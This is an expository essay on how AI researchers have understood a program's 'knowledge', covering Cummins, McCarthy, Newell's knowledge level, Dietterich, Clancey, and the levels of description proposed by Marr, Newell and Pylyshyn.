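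Smith hoped the questionnaire would reveal either a shared conception of the work or several distinct, coherent ones, and thought it unlikely that he would find neither. But Brachman and Smith, in *Special issue on knowledge representation*, described the replies as evidence of "an astounding range and variety of opinions". Newell counted 80-odd replies, many on behalf of entire projects, with answers of around ten single-spaced pages. He found no consensus on any question of substance, and neither he nor the editors could see a pattern in the disagreement. One respondent called standard practice in the field "the scandal of AI". Newell disagreed, since sciences often go through periods of diversity. But researchers of the time had no agreed meaning to appeal to when they said their programs contained knowledge.

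### The queen that comes out early

Cummins took his main example from Dennett. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but Dennett reported that this opinion did not appear at any of the rival program's many levels of explicit representation.

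Cummins first warned against looking only at the program's text. A program might contain the rule "in certain circumstances, set the goal of bringing out your highest-rated piece", and those circumstances might usually arise early. While running, it would then build the explicit goal of bringing out the queen. He put this case aside as boring and described others in which no such goal ever appears:

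- *The order of search.* The program considers its lowest-rated pieces first, and goes on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. Its standard of acceptability favours aggressive moves, because the programmer was thinking of the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive enough, so the program reaches the queen too soon.
- *The opponent's play.* The program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the program's knights.
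- *An instruction.* The program contains the line "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen", and executes it.

Cummins held that in each case the program has *inexplicit information*, meaning information we can state in a sentence although no symbol in the system has that content. He accepted this description but denied that the information was a belief. Even in the last case, he thought, the belief belongs to the programmer.

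The differences matter to anyone who plays the program. If good opponents draw the queen out, a beginner who leaves the knights alone may never see it move early. If the order of search is responsible, the program will keep its queen back whenever a lesser piece has an aggressive move. If the program executes an instruction, it will bring the queen out against anybody. The designer's remark was useful in all three cases, but we need to know the mechanism to predict when it will stop being useful. The remark also does badly on McCarthy's test of legitimacy. A person with this opinion could give reasons for it and might drop it after losing a few queens, but we can't infer either of these things about the program.

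The example raises a problem for Smith's hypothesis. If the program's tendency counts as knowledge that the process exhibits, even mistaken knowledge, the hypothesis is false because no part of the program represents that knowledge. If only stored items count as knowledge, the example doesn't refute the hypothesis, but the hypothesis has little content. Cummins's conditions avoid this problem because they cover more than storage. They let us ask whether an item serves as a premise and responds to evidence without first deciding that it must be a sentence.

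### Beliefs that nobody has stored

People believe countless things they have never considered, such as that the airport is bigger than the car. Philosophers call these *tacit* beliefs. McCarthy met the problem in 1958, when Bar-Hillel asked why he had said that the machine would have nearly all the premises in memory. McCarthy answered that he had deliberately left out sentences such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport." With *n* places in the county there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such sentences, and he was quite sure that people don't have each of them in memory. For 100 places, the advice taker could derive all 4,950 from 100 sentences placing each location in the county, the fact that the county is drivable, and the rule for driving.

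A tacit belief is then one that the program would readily deduce if the question came up. McCarthy's definition of common sense fits this well but doesn't settle how readily the program must deduce the belief. Counting every consequence of its sentences would credit the program with theorems that no one has proved. Counting only those it could deduce in one step would make its tacit beliefs depend on the size of its deduction routine's steps, so two programs with the same sentences could believe different things. A tacit belief also fails Smith's second condition, because it can't cause anything until the program has deduced it.

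A program can't store all its logic as sentences. Suppose the advice taker holds A and "if A then B", but has no built-in way to conclude B. Adding the sentence "if A, and if A then B, then B" wouldn't help, because the program would need a way to draw a conclusion from that sentence too, and adding another would only repeat the problem. At least one rule has to be something that the program does. McCarthy later insisted, against Dennett, that using modus ponens is different from believing it. For the advice taker, he planned to build in a single rule that combined modus ponens with the substitution of particular names into general statements. He conjectured that the division between conscious and unconscious thought in people might fall in a similar place, between rules that we use as premises and those that we simply obey.

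### Knowledge without any sentences

A program can also know particular facts without storing them. One of Cummins's examples is a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it starts on the capacitors, its place in the sequence means that it "has the information" that the power supply is working, though no symbol in its memory has to represent this.

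In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein based a method of designing robots, which he called *situated automata*, on this idea. Under his definition of knowledge, essentially the one Shoham took from research on networks, a machine knows whatever is true in every situation in which it could be in its present state. Suppose a robot has a switch that closes only when its bumper touches something, and opens again once the robot has backed away. When the switch is closed, the robot knows there is an obstacle in front of it. The designer can use logic to prove this, but the robot doesn't need to use logic itself.

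This seriously challenges the view that knowledge must consist of sentences, because the ascription is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's convenience. It accounts for belief less well. If the bumper sometimes sticks, the switch can be closed with nothing in front of the robot, and by the definition the robot then doesn't know about the obstacle even when there is one. The definition doesn't allow the robot to believe wrongly that an obstacle is there, although McCarthy's ascriptions were so useful in finding faults because they included false beliefs. We also couldn't tell the robot that the obstacle is a curtain it can push through. It would need a new circuit to use that fact, whereas McCarthy designed the advice taker to accept new facts as they came.

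Defenders of inner sentences have several replies to these cases. The best-known philosopher among them is Jerry Fodor, who hypothesized that we think in an inner language. Defenders can agree that built-in rules, circuits and sequences of steps carry information, and claim only that *reasoning* requires explicit premises. They can treat a tacit belief as a readiness to form an explicit one, or deny, with Cummins, that the chess program has an opinion about queens. They can also ask their opponents to explain how a system without structured sentences uses one fact to pursue goals that nobody anticipated.

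These replies are reasonable, but they make the claim much narrower. Smith's hypothesis covered all the knowledge that any intelligent process exhibits, while the defended version covers only the beliefs used in a piece of reasoning. The defender also needs a definition of reasoning that doesn't simply mean "operating on sentences", or no case could count against the claim.

Nobody writes sentences into a neural network, so anyone who calls one of its internal states a belief has to establish by experiment what a programmer could once read in a program listing. The methods that Chalmers discussed in 2025 correspond closely to Smith's two conditions. Probes test whether observers can read the state's content, and interventions test whether the state causes the behaviour. Cummins's conditions also require the state to combine with others to produce new conclusions, and the language model that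 put the Eiffel Tower in Rome failed an easy test of this. The state should also change when evidence counts against it. The Othello network's pattern changes as tiles change colour, but in ordinary play the network never receives evidence that it had an earlier position wrong. To test this condition, researchers would have to give a model a false fact and then good reason to doubt it, and see whether the same internal state changes along with the answer.

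## Newell's knowledge level

In his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in August 1980, Newell argued that knowledge belongs to a separate way of describing a machine, which leaves out its data structures. He thought that no list of sentences, such as the one McCarthy planned for the advice taker, could be a program's knowledge. He also thought AI researchers already used the word "knowledge" this way. When they said that a chess program couldn't avoid a draw because it didn't know about repeated positions, they meant that no amount of computing with its present instructions and data would make it avoid the draw.

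### What a level is

Engineers can describe one computer in several ways. Newell arranged these in levels, from the electrons in its devices, through the voltages in its circuits and the bits in its logic, to the expressions in its programs. He defined a *computer system level* by four things:

- a medium, which is what the system processes
- components, which do the processing
- laws of composition, which determine how components can form larger systems
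- laws of behaviour, which determine what the whole system does, given its components and structure

Programs are described at the *symbol level*. In the airline's program, the medium consists of expressions such as (BOSTON EVENING 2). The components are the memories that hold these expressions and the operations that change them. Designation links one expression to another, as when the address F1 leads to the flight's list. The law of behaviour is that the machine carries out its instructions one after another. The level below contains only rows of bits moving between registers, not flights or lists.

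Newell held that each level of a computer system has two definitions, which must agree. One makes no reference to other levels, so a programmer doesn't need to know anything about logic circuits. The other reduces the level to the one below, so an engineer can explain how circuits store a list.

Not every system can be described at every level. We can always ignore an object's colour and consider only its mass, but we can't always describe an electronic circuit as a logic circuit by ignoring details. An old radio, for example, amplifies voltages that don't represent 0s and 1s. Newell concluded that levels reflect the physical world, whereas he took Dennett's stances to depend on the observer.

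Each level also describes the machine only approximately. If a faulty chip changes one bit, the 2 in the flight's list can become a 3, and nobody can explain the extra seat from the program alone.

### One law and three ways to the airport

Newell's *knowledge level hypothesis* is that computer systems have another level immediately above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium and the principle of rationality as its law of behaviour. The system at this level is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body that can act. Its goals are themselves knowledge of states of affairs that it tries to bring about. At this level, the agent can know any amount and never forgets, and the description leaves out how it stores what it knows.

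Under Newell's *principle of rationality*, an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. "Selects" here means that the agent counts the action as a candidate. Newell added further principles to narrow the candidates.

Suppose Ann wants to be at the airport by six, and knows that a taxi or the train will get her there in time but the bus won't. Both the taxi and the train serve her goal, so under Newell's principle of *equipotence* she selects both. We can predict that she won't take the bus, but not which of the other two she will take.

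Now suppose that she also wants to spend less than ten pounds, and knows that only the train and the bus are that cheap. Newell's principle of *joint goal satisfaction* keeps only the actions that serve both goals:

{taxi, train} ∩ {train, bus} = {train}

We can now predict that she will take the train. Newell noted that general goals, such as saving money or effort, often settle a choice in this way.

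If the train drivers go on strike and Ann knows it, only the taxi will get her there in time and only the bus is cheap enough. The sets {taxi} and {bus} have no member in common, so we can't predict her choice. If she hasn't heard about the strike, we should still expect her to set off for the station, because a limit on what an agent can do affects which action it selects only if the agent knows about the limit.

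We could add that Ann cares more about catching her flight than about the money, and predict that she will take the taxi. Newell allowed for such preferences, and for rules about risk taken from decision theory. But he denied that anyone could extend the principle until it always determined the action.

### The lady or the tiger

Newell's example was a short story by Frank Stockton, *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king has caught his daughter's lover and makes him open one of two identical doors in a public arena. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a lady whom he must marry at once. The princess has found out what is behind each door and knows that the lady will be her chief rival. She nods almost imperceptibly towards one door, and her lover goes straight to it. The story ends with the question of which door she chose.

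The princess in Newell's example wants her lover to live but doesn't want her rival to have him. If she nods towards the lady's door, he lives but her rival gets him, and if she nods towards the tiger's door, he dies, so no action achieves both goals. Newell held that even a complete account of her knowledge would not reveal her choice, and that the dilemma was the princess's own, not the scientist's. She did choose, but perhaps only a description at the symbol level could explain how. Newell called this the *radical incompleteness* of the knowledge level, because whole ranges of behaviour may have no description at that level.

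A decision theorist would reply that the princess must value one outcome more than the other, and that this preference determines her choice. Newell answered in a footnote that we can always assign an agent a complete set of preferences that settles every choice, but that doing so abandons the attempt to connect actions with goals through knowledge. He was right if our only evidence for the preference is her nod. But if she had already given up her jewels and risked prison to keep her lover safe, we would have good reason to predict that she would choose the lady. Lewis relies on inferences like this when he interprets Karl as a rational agent.

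### Knowledge without a place

Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent that lets us compute its behaviour by the principle of rationality. Knowledge in this sense doesn't have to be true. Philosophers usually define knowledge as justified true belief, and Newell acknowledged that by their standards AI deals only with belief.

Newell explained the definition with a diagram of an observer and an agent. Suppose Ben, the observer, is predicting how Ann, the agent, will travel. He ascribes to her some knowledge K, which includes the train times, and some goals G. Ann really has a symbol system S, which allows her to act as if she had K and G. Ben's knowledge, K′, includes K and the fact that K is what Ann knows. But Ben also has only a symbol system, S′, with which he calculates what someone with K and G would do. Newell concluded that the pair operates "without there being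 any physical structure that is the knowledge."

Ben can predict what Ann will do without a theory of her brain. He can imagine having her goals, look at the same timetable, and work out what he would do. Newell thought this method works because most of the knowledge Ben ascribes to Ann is about a world he can inspect too.

On Newell's account, K can't simply be the part of S that stores the train times. He argued that a structure identical to an agent's knowledge would have to contain every truth the agent could respond to, and that there is no limit to these. A chess player looking at a board can find out whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on. The player and the board are finite, but an observer who doesn't know how the player thinks can't say where the list stops. So the player can hold only something that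 produces these truths when they are needed.

The knowledge level therefore departs from the levels below it in four ways.

| | Levels below | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variety | Many ways of assembling a few types of component | What the agent knows and wants, since every agent has the same parts |
| How behaviour arises | Each component acts on its own input | One principle connects actions to goals directly |
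| What a full description settles | All later behaviour, given the starting conditions and inputs | Sometimes the next action, often only a set of candidates |
| Medium | Passive physical states, such as voltages | No physical state, only what processes can extract from data |

Newell defended using a single overall principle by comparing it with Fermat's principle in optics, which states that light takes the path of least time. A physicist can use Fermat's principle to predict where a ray will go without describing what happens at each point, although such a description also exists.

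### Representation as knowledge plus access

Data structures are still important in Newell's account as parts of a *representation*, which he defined as a symbol system that encodes a body of knowledge. His slogan was that representation equals knowledge plus access. Two representations can encode the same knowledge but differ greatly in how much computation is needed to use it.

A puzzle that Newell discussed elsewhere in the address illustrates this. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the other 62. A program that represents the problem as ways of laying dominoes has to search an enormous number of arrangements. One that represents it as numbers of black and white squares can answer at once. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain,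 and the dominoes cannot cover them all because each covers one square of each colour. Both programs know the rules, but only the second has easy access to the answer.

Newell also used the distinction to classify research. He placed the main contribution of MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections, at the knowledge level because the program captured what medical experts know. Its method of working backwards from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it was already well understood.

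Hans Berliner's contribution to backgammon was at the symbol level. His program scored positions with several formulas, each suited to a different type of position. The score could jump when the program switched formulas, and a program might reject a good move merely because it crossed that boundary. Berliner smoothed out the jumps, and his program beat the world champion. According to Newell, this change radically improved the program without adding to what anyone knew about backgammon.

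Newell also used the distinction to take a position on logic between its advocates and its critics. He thought logic was the right tool for analysing what an agent knows, but only one of many ways for the agent to represent that knowledge. He once put this to McCarthy in public, and McCarthy "denied it flat out."

They also disagreed about one of McCarthy's examples. Someone tells a program that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number and that Pat has dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat has dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number, because Pat may not know that the two numbers are the same. In a straightforward logical notation, "Mike's number" and "Mary's number" name the same thing, so the program can replace one with the other and reach both conclusions.

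Newell thought the difficulty would disappear if the program modelled Pat as an agent with a separate memory, in which the number appears only under Mike's name. He admitted that his treatment was "a little cavalier". For example, if the program knows only that Pat knows either Mike's number or his address, the program can't determine what to put in Pat's memory.

### Knowing everything that follows

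Newell ascribed to an agent the *logical closure* of the sentences in its knowledge, meaning everything that follows from them together. By this standard, anyone who has just learned the axioms of geometry already knows every theorem. Philosophers had considered the same proposal and rejected it because such counterexamples are easy to find.

Newell accepted the counterexamples. He called the knowledge level an approximation, poor for predicting whether people will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, but good for predicting that they can find their own bedroom or add a column of figures. He recognised that this could look like a dodge that would excuse any theory. He answered that researchers also have a better approximation, the symbol level, which they can use to explain how an agent searches for consequences and which ones it finds in time.

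This is a good defence if we have the program's listing. It is weaker for people because, as Newell admitted, we have no good way of determining exactly which inferences a person will make. He observed that in everyday life we combine the two levels by allowing for forgetting, not expecting people to see remote consequences, and expecting less of them under stress. We do this with crude ideas about how people think, so we can often explain a failure of the knowledge level only after it has happened.

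### Learning that doesn't show

Closure causes particular trouble with learning, which Newell's address largely left aside. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) examined several learning programs to see whether they gained knowledge in Newell's sense. One was LEX, which solved integration problems in calculus. It started with the standard rules of integration and could in principle solve any solvable problem by trying the rules in every order. With practice it learned which rules to try first and became faster. But the solutions already followed from the rules, so by Newell's definition LEX knew them all before it began, and learning added nothing to its knowledge.

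The same argument implies that a chess grandmaster knows no more about chess than a beginner who has just learned the rules, since the outcome of every possible game follows from the rules. Dietterich found this unsatisfying and suggested dividing the grandmaster into two systems, one that knows the rules and another that stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions. Years of study would then add knowledge to the second system. So whether a player has gained knowledge depends on where we draw the system's boundary. McCarthy and Hayes made a similar point about what an automaton can do.

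Programs that generalise from examples raise the opposite problem, because they seem to end up knowing more than they could have deduced. Suppose that AQ11, a program of this type, receives three examples:

- a small red square, which is pretty
- a big black circle, which is pretty
- a small black circle, which isn't

AQ11 may conclude that everything big or red is pretty. Its examples don't imply this, because they fit "everything big or square is pretty" equally well. To predict its conclusion at the knowledge level, we would have to ascribe some earlier belief to the program, such as that either "everything big or red is pretty" or "everything big or black is pretty" is true. The small black circle isn't pretty, which eliminates the second, so the program could deduce the first.

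Researchers gave the program AQ11 290 examples of diseased soybean plants, from which it inferred rules for diagnosing fifteen diseases. To explain this at the knowledge level, we would have to say that AQ11 had always had suitable beliefs about soybeans, which Dietterich called absurd. The program preferred rules with as few alternatives as possible, which is a preference about how to write rules rather than a belief about plants. He concluded that AQ11 does gain knowledge when it generalizes from examples to a rule, but that we can't predict this step at the knowledge level. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) later described this type of learning in Soar, a problem-solving system that Newell had helped to design.

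### Whether the definition is circular

Newell defined knowledge as whatever makes an agent's behaviour rational, and rationality as acting on knowledge. One could object that no behaviour could then count against the principle of rationality, because we can always ascribe knowledge and goals that fit the behaviour.

In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich used the cartoon cat Garfield to illustrate how we ascribe goals and knowledge to explain behavior. Garfield walks to a refrigerator and eats a plate of lasagne, a meat loaf and a carton of milk. This is rational if his goal is to eat and he knows that refrigerators contain food. But it would be just as rational if he believed that the refrigerator was about to explode and that he could prevent this only by eating its contents.

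Dietterich also pointed out that goals ascribed in this way never conflict, because the agent has settled any conflict by the time it acts. In Newell's own example, once the princess has nodded towards the tiger's door, an observer who works backwards from the nod can say that she simply wanted her lover dead. This description leaves out her dilemma, which was the point of the story.

Newell can escape the objection if we have to use the same ascription in new situations. If Garfield sees a plate of lasagne, the theory that he likes food predicts that he will walk over and eat it, while the theory about the exploding refrigerator doesn't. Similarly, physicists often infer a force from the acceleration it causes, which would explain nothing if they invented a new force for each acceleration. Newell wrote that goals are fairly stable and that an observer can inspect the agent's surroundings,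 so we can't change the ascription freely from one moment to the next.

Newell's definition, as worded, admits too much. If we say the fish-tank box believes that hot water is cold and that its fan is a heater, we can still compute everything the box does. By Newell's definition, this swapped description therefore ascribes knowledge as well as the ordinary one does. McCarthy excluded it by requiring that beliefs come from observation, and Newell's definition needs a similar condition. Dietterich supplied a looser one, that observers should use their own knowledge to choose the most plausible description.

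Newell reported that when AI researchers explained a program's action by its knowledge of some fact, they meant that a structure in the program held that fact and had helped to select the action. His definition doesn't require any such structure. In another of Dietterich's examples, a monkey pushes a chair under some bananas, climbs up and grasps them. Dietterich thought it correct to say that the monkey knows how to reach the bananas, even if it was following an automatic routine and nothing inside it corresponded to that knowledge. He was right by Newell's definition, but an engineer trying to correct a false belief in the monkey would find no such structure to change.

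### Clancey's reinterpretation

William Clancey, who had studied how to build expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge), drew a more drastic conclusion from Newell's definition. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), he argued that knowledge is not a substance that anyone can store. He said that builders of expert systems were making a new model, often the first, of how some part of the world behaves, although they spoke of extracting knowledge from a specialist's head as though it were already there as rules.

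Clancey compared knowledge to tennis elbow, which can't be explained by studying the arm alone or the court alone because it results from a long history of interaction between them. He held that an observer ascribes knowledge to a person to describe regular patterns in how the person deals with an environment. Looking for that knowledge among mechanisms in the head would then be a *category mistake*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for errors such as seeing all the colleges and asking where the university is.

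Clancey supported this with Newell's own remarks. Newell had preferred not to call an agent's body of knowledge a memory, and had written that knowledge can only be created "dynamically in time". Clancey took this to mean that the observer creates knowledge while making sense of the agent. But Newell was describing how the agent's own processes produce knowledge from stored structures as needed. Newell also held that an agent's knowledge corresponds to those structures and processes at the symbol level, which Clancey denied.

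Clancey's claim that knowledge describes the agent and its environment together is well supported by the fish-tank box, which needs a different belief predicate when someone moves it to the other tank. He also held that representations exist only where someone can perceive them, in speech, drawings, programs or silent speech. This is much harder to accept, because the General Problem Solver's stored goals determined which rule it tried next whether or not anybody printed them out. The comparison with tennis elbow has a similar limit. Although the injury came from playing tennis, there is now something wrong with the arm, and it hurts when the player lifts a kettle. If Ann learned the train times from the station's timetable, something in her must also have changed, since she can recite them at home.

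In a later chapter, also called *The knowledge level reinterpreted* (1993), Clancey extended his account to people working with technology. He treated models of reasoning as descriptions of how people look for evidence, ask questions and write things down. He thought such models were brittle because people constantly reinterpret the rules they follow.

### Newell's regrets

Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years*, counted 328 citations of Newell's published address, more than for any of his other papers. Most of them came over a decade after it appeared. But Basden found surprisingly little discussion of the theory itself. People had adopted the term "knowledge level" because it expressed a distinction they already felt.

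In *Reflections on the knowledge level*, published posthumously in 1993, Newell wrote that "no one has taken seriously" the proposition that the knowledge level was not an invention. According to the AI researcher Daniel Bobrow, Newell's main surprise and regret was that nobody had worked out the approach in technical detail. Dietterich's analysis of learning programs is a partial exception, and it showed that working out the detail could damage Newell's theory, which left out two common ways in which programs improve. Young and West, in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, later defended Newell by appealing to philosophical pragmatism, which ties the reality of a general concept to its practical effects.

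### What the level takes for granted

Near the end of the address, Newell wrote that the knowledge level assumes aboutness rather than explaining it. He thought the explanation lay partly at the symbol level, in what it means for symbols to designate things outside the system, and partly at lower levels, in the mechanisms that make designation possible.

This is a large concession, because the definition of knowledge depends on an observer who already has thoughts about the world. When Ben ascribes to Ann the knowledge that the train leaves at ten past four, he identifies her knowledge by a sentence that he understands. In Newell's diagram, Ben's own thought about the train can be treated in the same way, as knowledge that a further observer ascribes to him, but adding observers never explains how the first thought came to be about a train.

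Newell ended this regress with symbol systems. Ann's symbols are about the train if they designate it. But designation is the relation that caused the problems with the airline's seat count and the cancelled flight. If those problems can be solved, Newell's theory is a convenient way to state what Ann or a program knows about the world. If they can't, we can still use it to predict which way Ann will travel, but we have no further reason to think that her knowledge, or a program's, is about trains.

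## Levels of description in Marr, Newell and Pylyshyn

Around 1980, several researchers besides Newell proposed explaining thinking systems at more than one level. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn each proposed three levels, and later writers often treat these schemes as the same. The schemes differ most at the top level, where we might hope to find a machine's beliefs and goals.

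### Marr's cash register

Disappointment with brain research led Marr to his levels of description. He had proposed that the cerebellum is a large, simple memory for learning movements. But in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of *Vision* (1982), he wrote that this theory, even if correct, did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He thought recordings from single nerve cells had the same limitation. If somebody found a cell that fires only when we see our grandmother, we would know that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how it could be constructed from the outputs of other cells.

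He thought researchers had left out an analysis of the task itself, and he used a supermarket cash register to show what one would look like. The register adds prices, and Marr explained why it adds, rather than multiplying, by four things that people expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price the same.
- The order of the goods makes no difference.
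- Paying for the goods in two separate piles comes to the same total.
- Buying something and returning it costs nothing overall.

Marr called this part of the explanation the *computational theory*. Treated purely as algebra, these conditions don't single out addition, though Marr wrote that they define it by a mathematical theorem. A register that combined two prices *a* and *b* into ∛(*a*³ + *b*³) would meet all four conditions, but it would charge about £1.26 for two £1 loaves. We can rule it out because a shopper who buys the loaves separately pays £2. So the reasons at Marr's top level depend on facts about money and shops as well as on the machine.

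Marr's middle level consists of a *representation* and an *algorithm*. A cash register might represent prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds 9. Another machine might use binary digits. Each representation makes some information easy to get and other information hard. Decimal notation makes it easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten but hard to see that 1,024 is a power of two, and binary does the reverse.

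Marr's bottom level is the hardware, and the same algorithm can run on different hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a cash register. Two engineers used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. For example, the spot we see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by hardware. For the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions, Marr accepted that some nerve circuit with two stable states must be involved, but thought few people would be satisfied by an explanation that left out the fact that the drawing fits two different solid cubes.

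Marr could have used more than three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr 1976) had listed four, including one between the algorithm and the hardware at which the algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

### Pylyshyn's test

Pylyshyn set out his levels in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition* and restated them in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998). In the later version, the *semantic* level concerns what a system represents, including what a person knows and wants. The *symbolic* level concerns the codes that carry this content, and the *physical* level concerns the body or machine. We use biology to explain why people react slowly after drinking, but we explain why an audience has come to a lecture by its belief that there would be one.

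An explanation at the symbolic level has to assume some basic operations that the system simply performs, which Pylyshyn called the *functional architecture*. An engineer can find a computer's basic operations in its manual, but a psychologist has to infer a person's from evidence. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn (1984) proposed testing whether an operation is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that it does not change in ways that make sense given what the person believes or wants. If a basic operation did change in these ways, we would need to explain it by beliefs and goals, and could no longer use it to explain how beliefs and goals affect behaviour.

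For example, two equal lines look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, even after we have measured them. Our beliefs change our judgement of their length but not how they look, so the judgement fails the test and the process that makes them look unequal passes it.

The words "in ways that make sense" matter because a belief can also affect thinking in ways unrelated to its content. If Ann is afraid of missing her flight, she may add up her taxi fare badly, but probably only because her belief makes her nervous, and any other frightening belief would have done the same. If she made mistakes only when they saved her money, we would have to look for her reason for making them.

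Pylyshyn warned that although the test shows that a process that changes with beliefs is not basic, one that doesn't change may still consist of smaller steps. He therefore wanted other evidence too, such as what people report while solving a problem and how long they take. Mistakes can also help, as when researchers had to suppose many detailed rules to explain children's subtraction errors that looked like random silliness.

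### One program in all three schemes

Suppose an office uses a program to pay its bills. A supplier charges £12 for paper, £7 for ink and £4 for stamps, and gives the total as £23. The program adds the prices, compares the result with the supplier's total, and checks a record of whether the goods have arrived. If the totals match and the goods are recorded as having arrived, it pays the bill. Otherwise it sends the bill to a clerk.

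| | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | *Computational theory.* It turns prices, a stated total and a delivery record into "pay" or "refer". It adds because separate debts add up, and it checks because the office owes nothing for missing goods. | *Knowledge level.* It knows that the goods have come and cost £23. It wants to pay what the office owes and no more, so it selects paying. | *Semantic level.* It pays because it represents the total as correct and the goods as delivered. |
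| Middle | *Representation and algorithm.* It holds prices as decimal digits, adds from the right, carries 1, and compares the two totals digit by digit. | *Symbol level.* It reads expressions such as (PAPER 12), writes (SUM 23) and carries out its instructions in order. | *Symbolic level.* Two codes have the same form and a third has the form YES, so it issues the payment code. |
| Bottom | *Hardware.* Transistors do the work, though gear wheels could. | *Several levels.* Rows of bits move between registers, logic circuits combine bits, and electrical circuits carry voltages. | *Physical level.* Voltages change, and a power cut stops everything. |

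If a clerk changes the delivery record from YES to NO, the program refuses to pay, but it still adds the prices to £23. By Pylyshyn's test, the decision to pay depends on what the program represents. Adding isn't a basic operation here, because the program gets 13 from the right-hand column, writes 3 and carries 1. The test doesn't reveal these smaller steps, so by the test alone adding could be basic.

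A more serious limit is that the test cannot show whether the program has beliefs. Pylyshyn required independent reason to think that a person's beliefs or goals have changed. With the program, we have to assume that the delivery record is a belief before we can count a change to the record as a change of belief. If we already accept that something has beliefs, the test can separate the parts of it that respond to them from the parts that don't.

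### Why the top levels differ

The essay *Marr's Three Levels* lists Marr's levels, Pylyshyn's levels and the textbook trio of content, form and medium as versions of one distinction, which it describes as promising but misleading. The table suggests that the problem is mainly in the top row, which contains three different kinds of description, while the lower rows match fairly well.

Marr's theory of the cash register gives a function and the reasons for computing it, but those reasons are the shop's. The register doesn't want customers to pay the right amount. Marr's main subject, vision, provides better examples. He praised Berthold Horn's work on how we might recover an object's shape from its shading. Horn wrote an equation relating the brightness of each point in an image to the shape of the surface, so if we know the lighting and how the surface reflects light, we can solve for the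 shape. This is a good example of a computational theory, and it contains no agent choosing what to do.

Saying that the register knows the prices and wants to display their sum only repeats that it adds, although Newell gave this ascription some encouragement by remarking that the knowledge level is useful for all computer programs. His principle of rationality explains why an agent selects one action rather than others, and the register has no alternatives. The bill program is a borderline case because it can pay or refer a bill. But it would pay a bill even if doing so caused a larger debt to go unpaid, unless someone had written an instruction covering this.

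Marr wanted constraints strong enough to determine one function, but Newell allowed a complete description at the knowledge level to leave several actions open or to yield no prediction, as with the princess and the two doors. Her beliefs and goals do not define a function that determines what she will do.

Pylyshyn's top level, the semantic level, differs from both Marr's and Newell's. Like Newell, he ascribed beliefs and goals, but he also used this level to explain perception and memory, which often involve no choice. He and Marr also placed some questions at different levels. Pylyshyn explained why a calculator's √ key produces square roots at the symbolic level, by describing the calculator's method. Marr would have started by asking what a square root is and why anyone would want the machine to compute one.

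So a good computational theory of a system is not enough to show that the system has goals. The theory describes what the system is good for. To say that the system is trying to achieve anything, we need further evidence, such as its finding a new way to the same result when we block the usual one.

### Whether levels exist in nature

Newell thought that the levels were real, since some systems, such as an old radio, have no description at some of them. He also argued that each genuine level has a *technology*, a set of routine methods for building systems specified at that level. Engineers can turn any reasonable logic diagram into a working circuit, for example. But they can't create a new level between circuits and logic just by thinking of one, because "nature has a say" in which technologies are possible.

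This is a strong argument for the levels that computer engineers use every day, but it was much weaker for the knowledge level. Nobody in 1980 could specify what an agent should know and want and then build it by routine methods, so by Newell's own criterion the knowledge level did not yet have a technology. In his address, he included goal-directed systems among those that engineers had no general way to generate, and he called the prospect of finding such a method "mostly hope".

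Newell's remark that Dennett's levels were "ascribed entirely to the observer" was a fair reading of Dennett's 1978 book *Brainstorms*. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes the claim in *Brainstorms* that we decide on pragmatic grounds whether something is an intentional system, without asking whether it really has beliefs.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained more exactly what is objective about a description. He printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, so that five black bars appeared, and then added different amounts of random noise. The surest way to send such a picture is to send one *bit*, a 0 or a 1, for each dot, which takes 900 bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than this dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it.

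If 9 of the 900 dots are wrong, we can send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, so the list takes 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter than the 900 bits needed to send every dot. If 225 dots are wrong, the list takes 2,250 bits, and sending every dot is shorter. But a code that uses fewer bits for the dots that are right, because they are more common, can still reduce the message to about 730 bits plus the rule, so the bars are still a real pattern. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code based on the bars saves anything.

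Dennett applied this to Conway's Game of Life, the grid on which McCarthy had imagined his robots. In principle, patterns on the grid can form a computer that plays chess. By one calculation it would need about ten trillion cells and, at a millimetre per cell, would fill a screen three kilometres wide. We could predict its next move by applying the rule of Life to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. We could also take the intentional stance and work out a good chess move, which is riskier but vastly quicker. The second method works because of how the cells are arranged, not because of how we choose to look at them.

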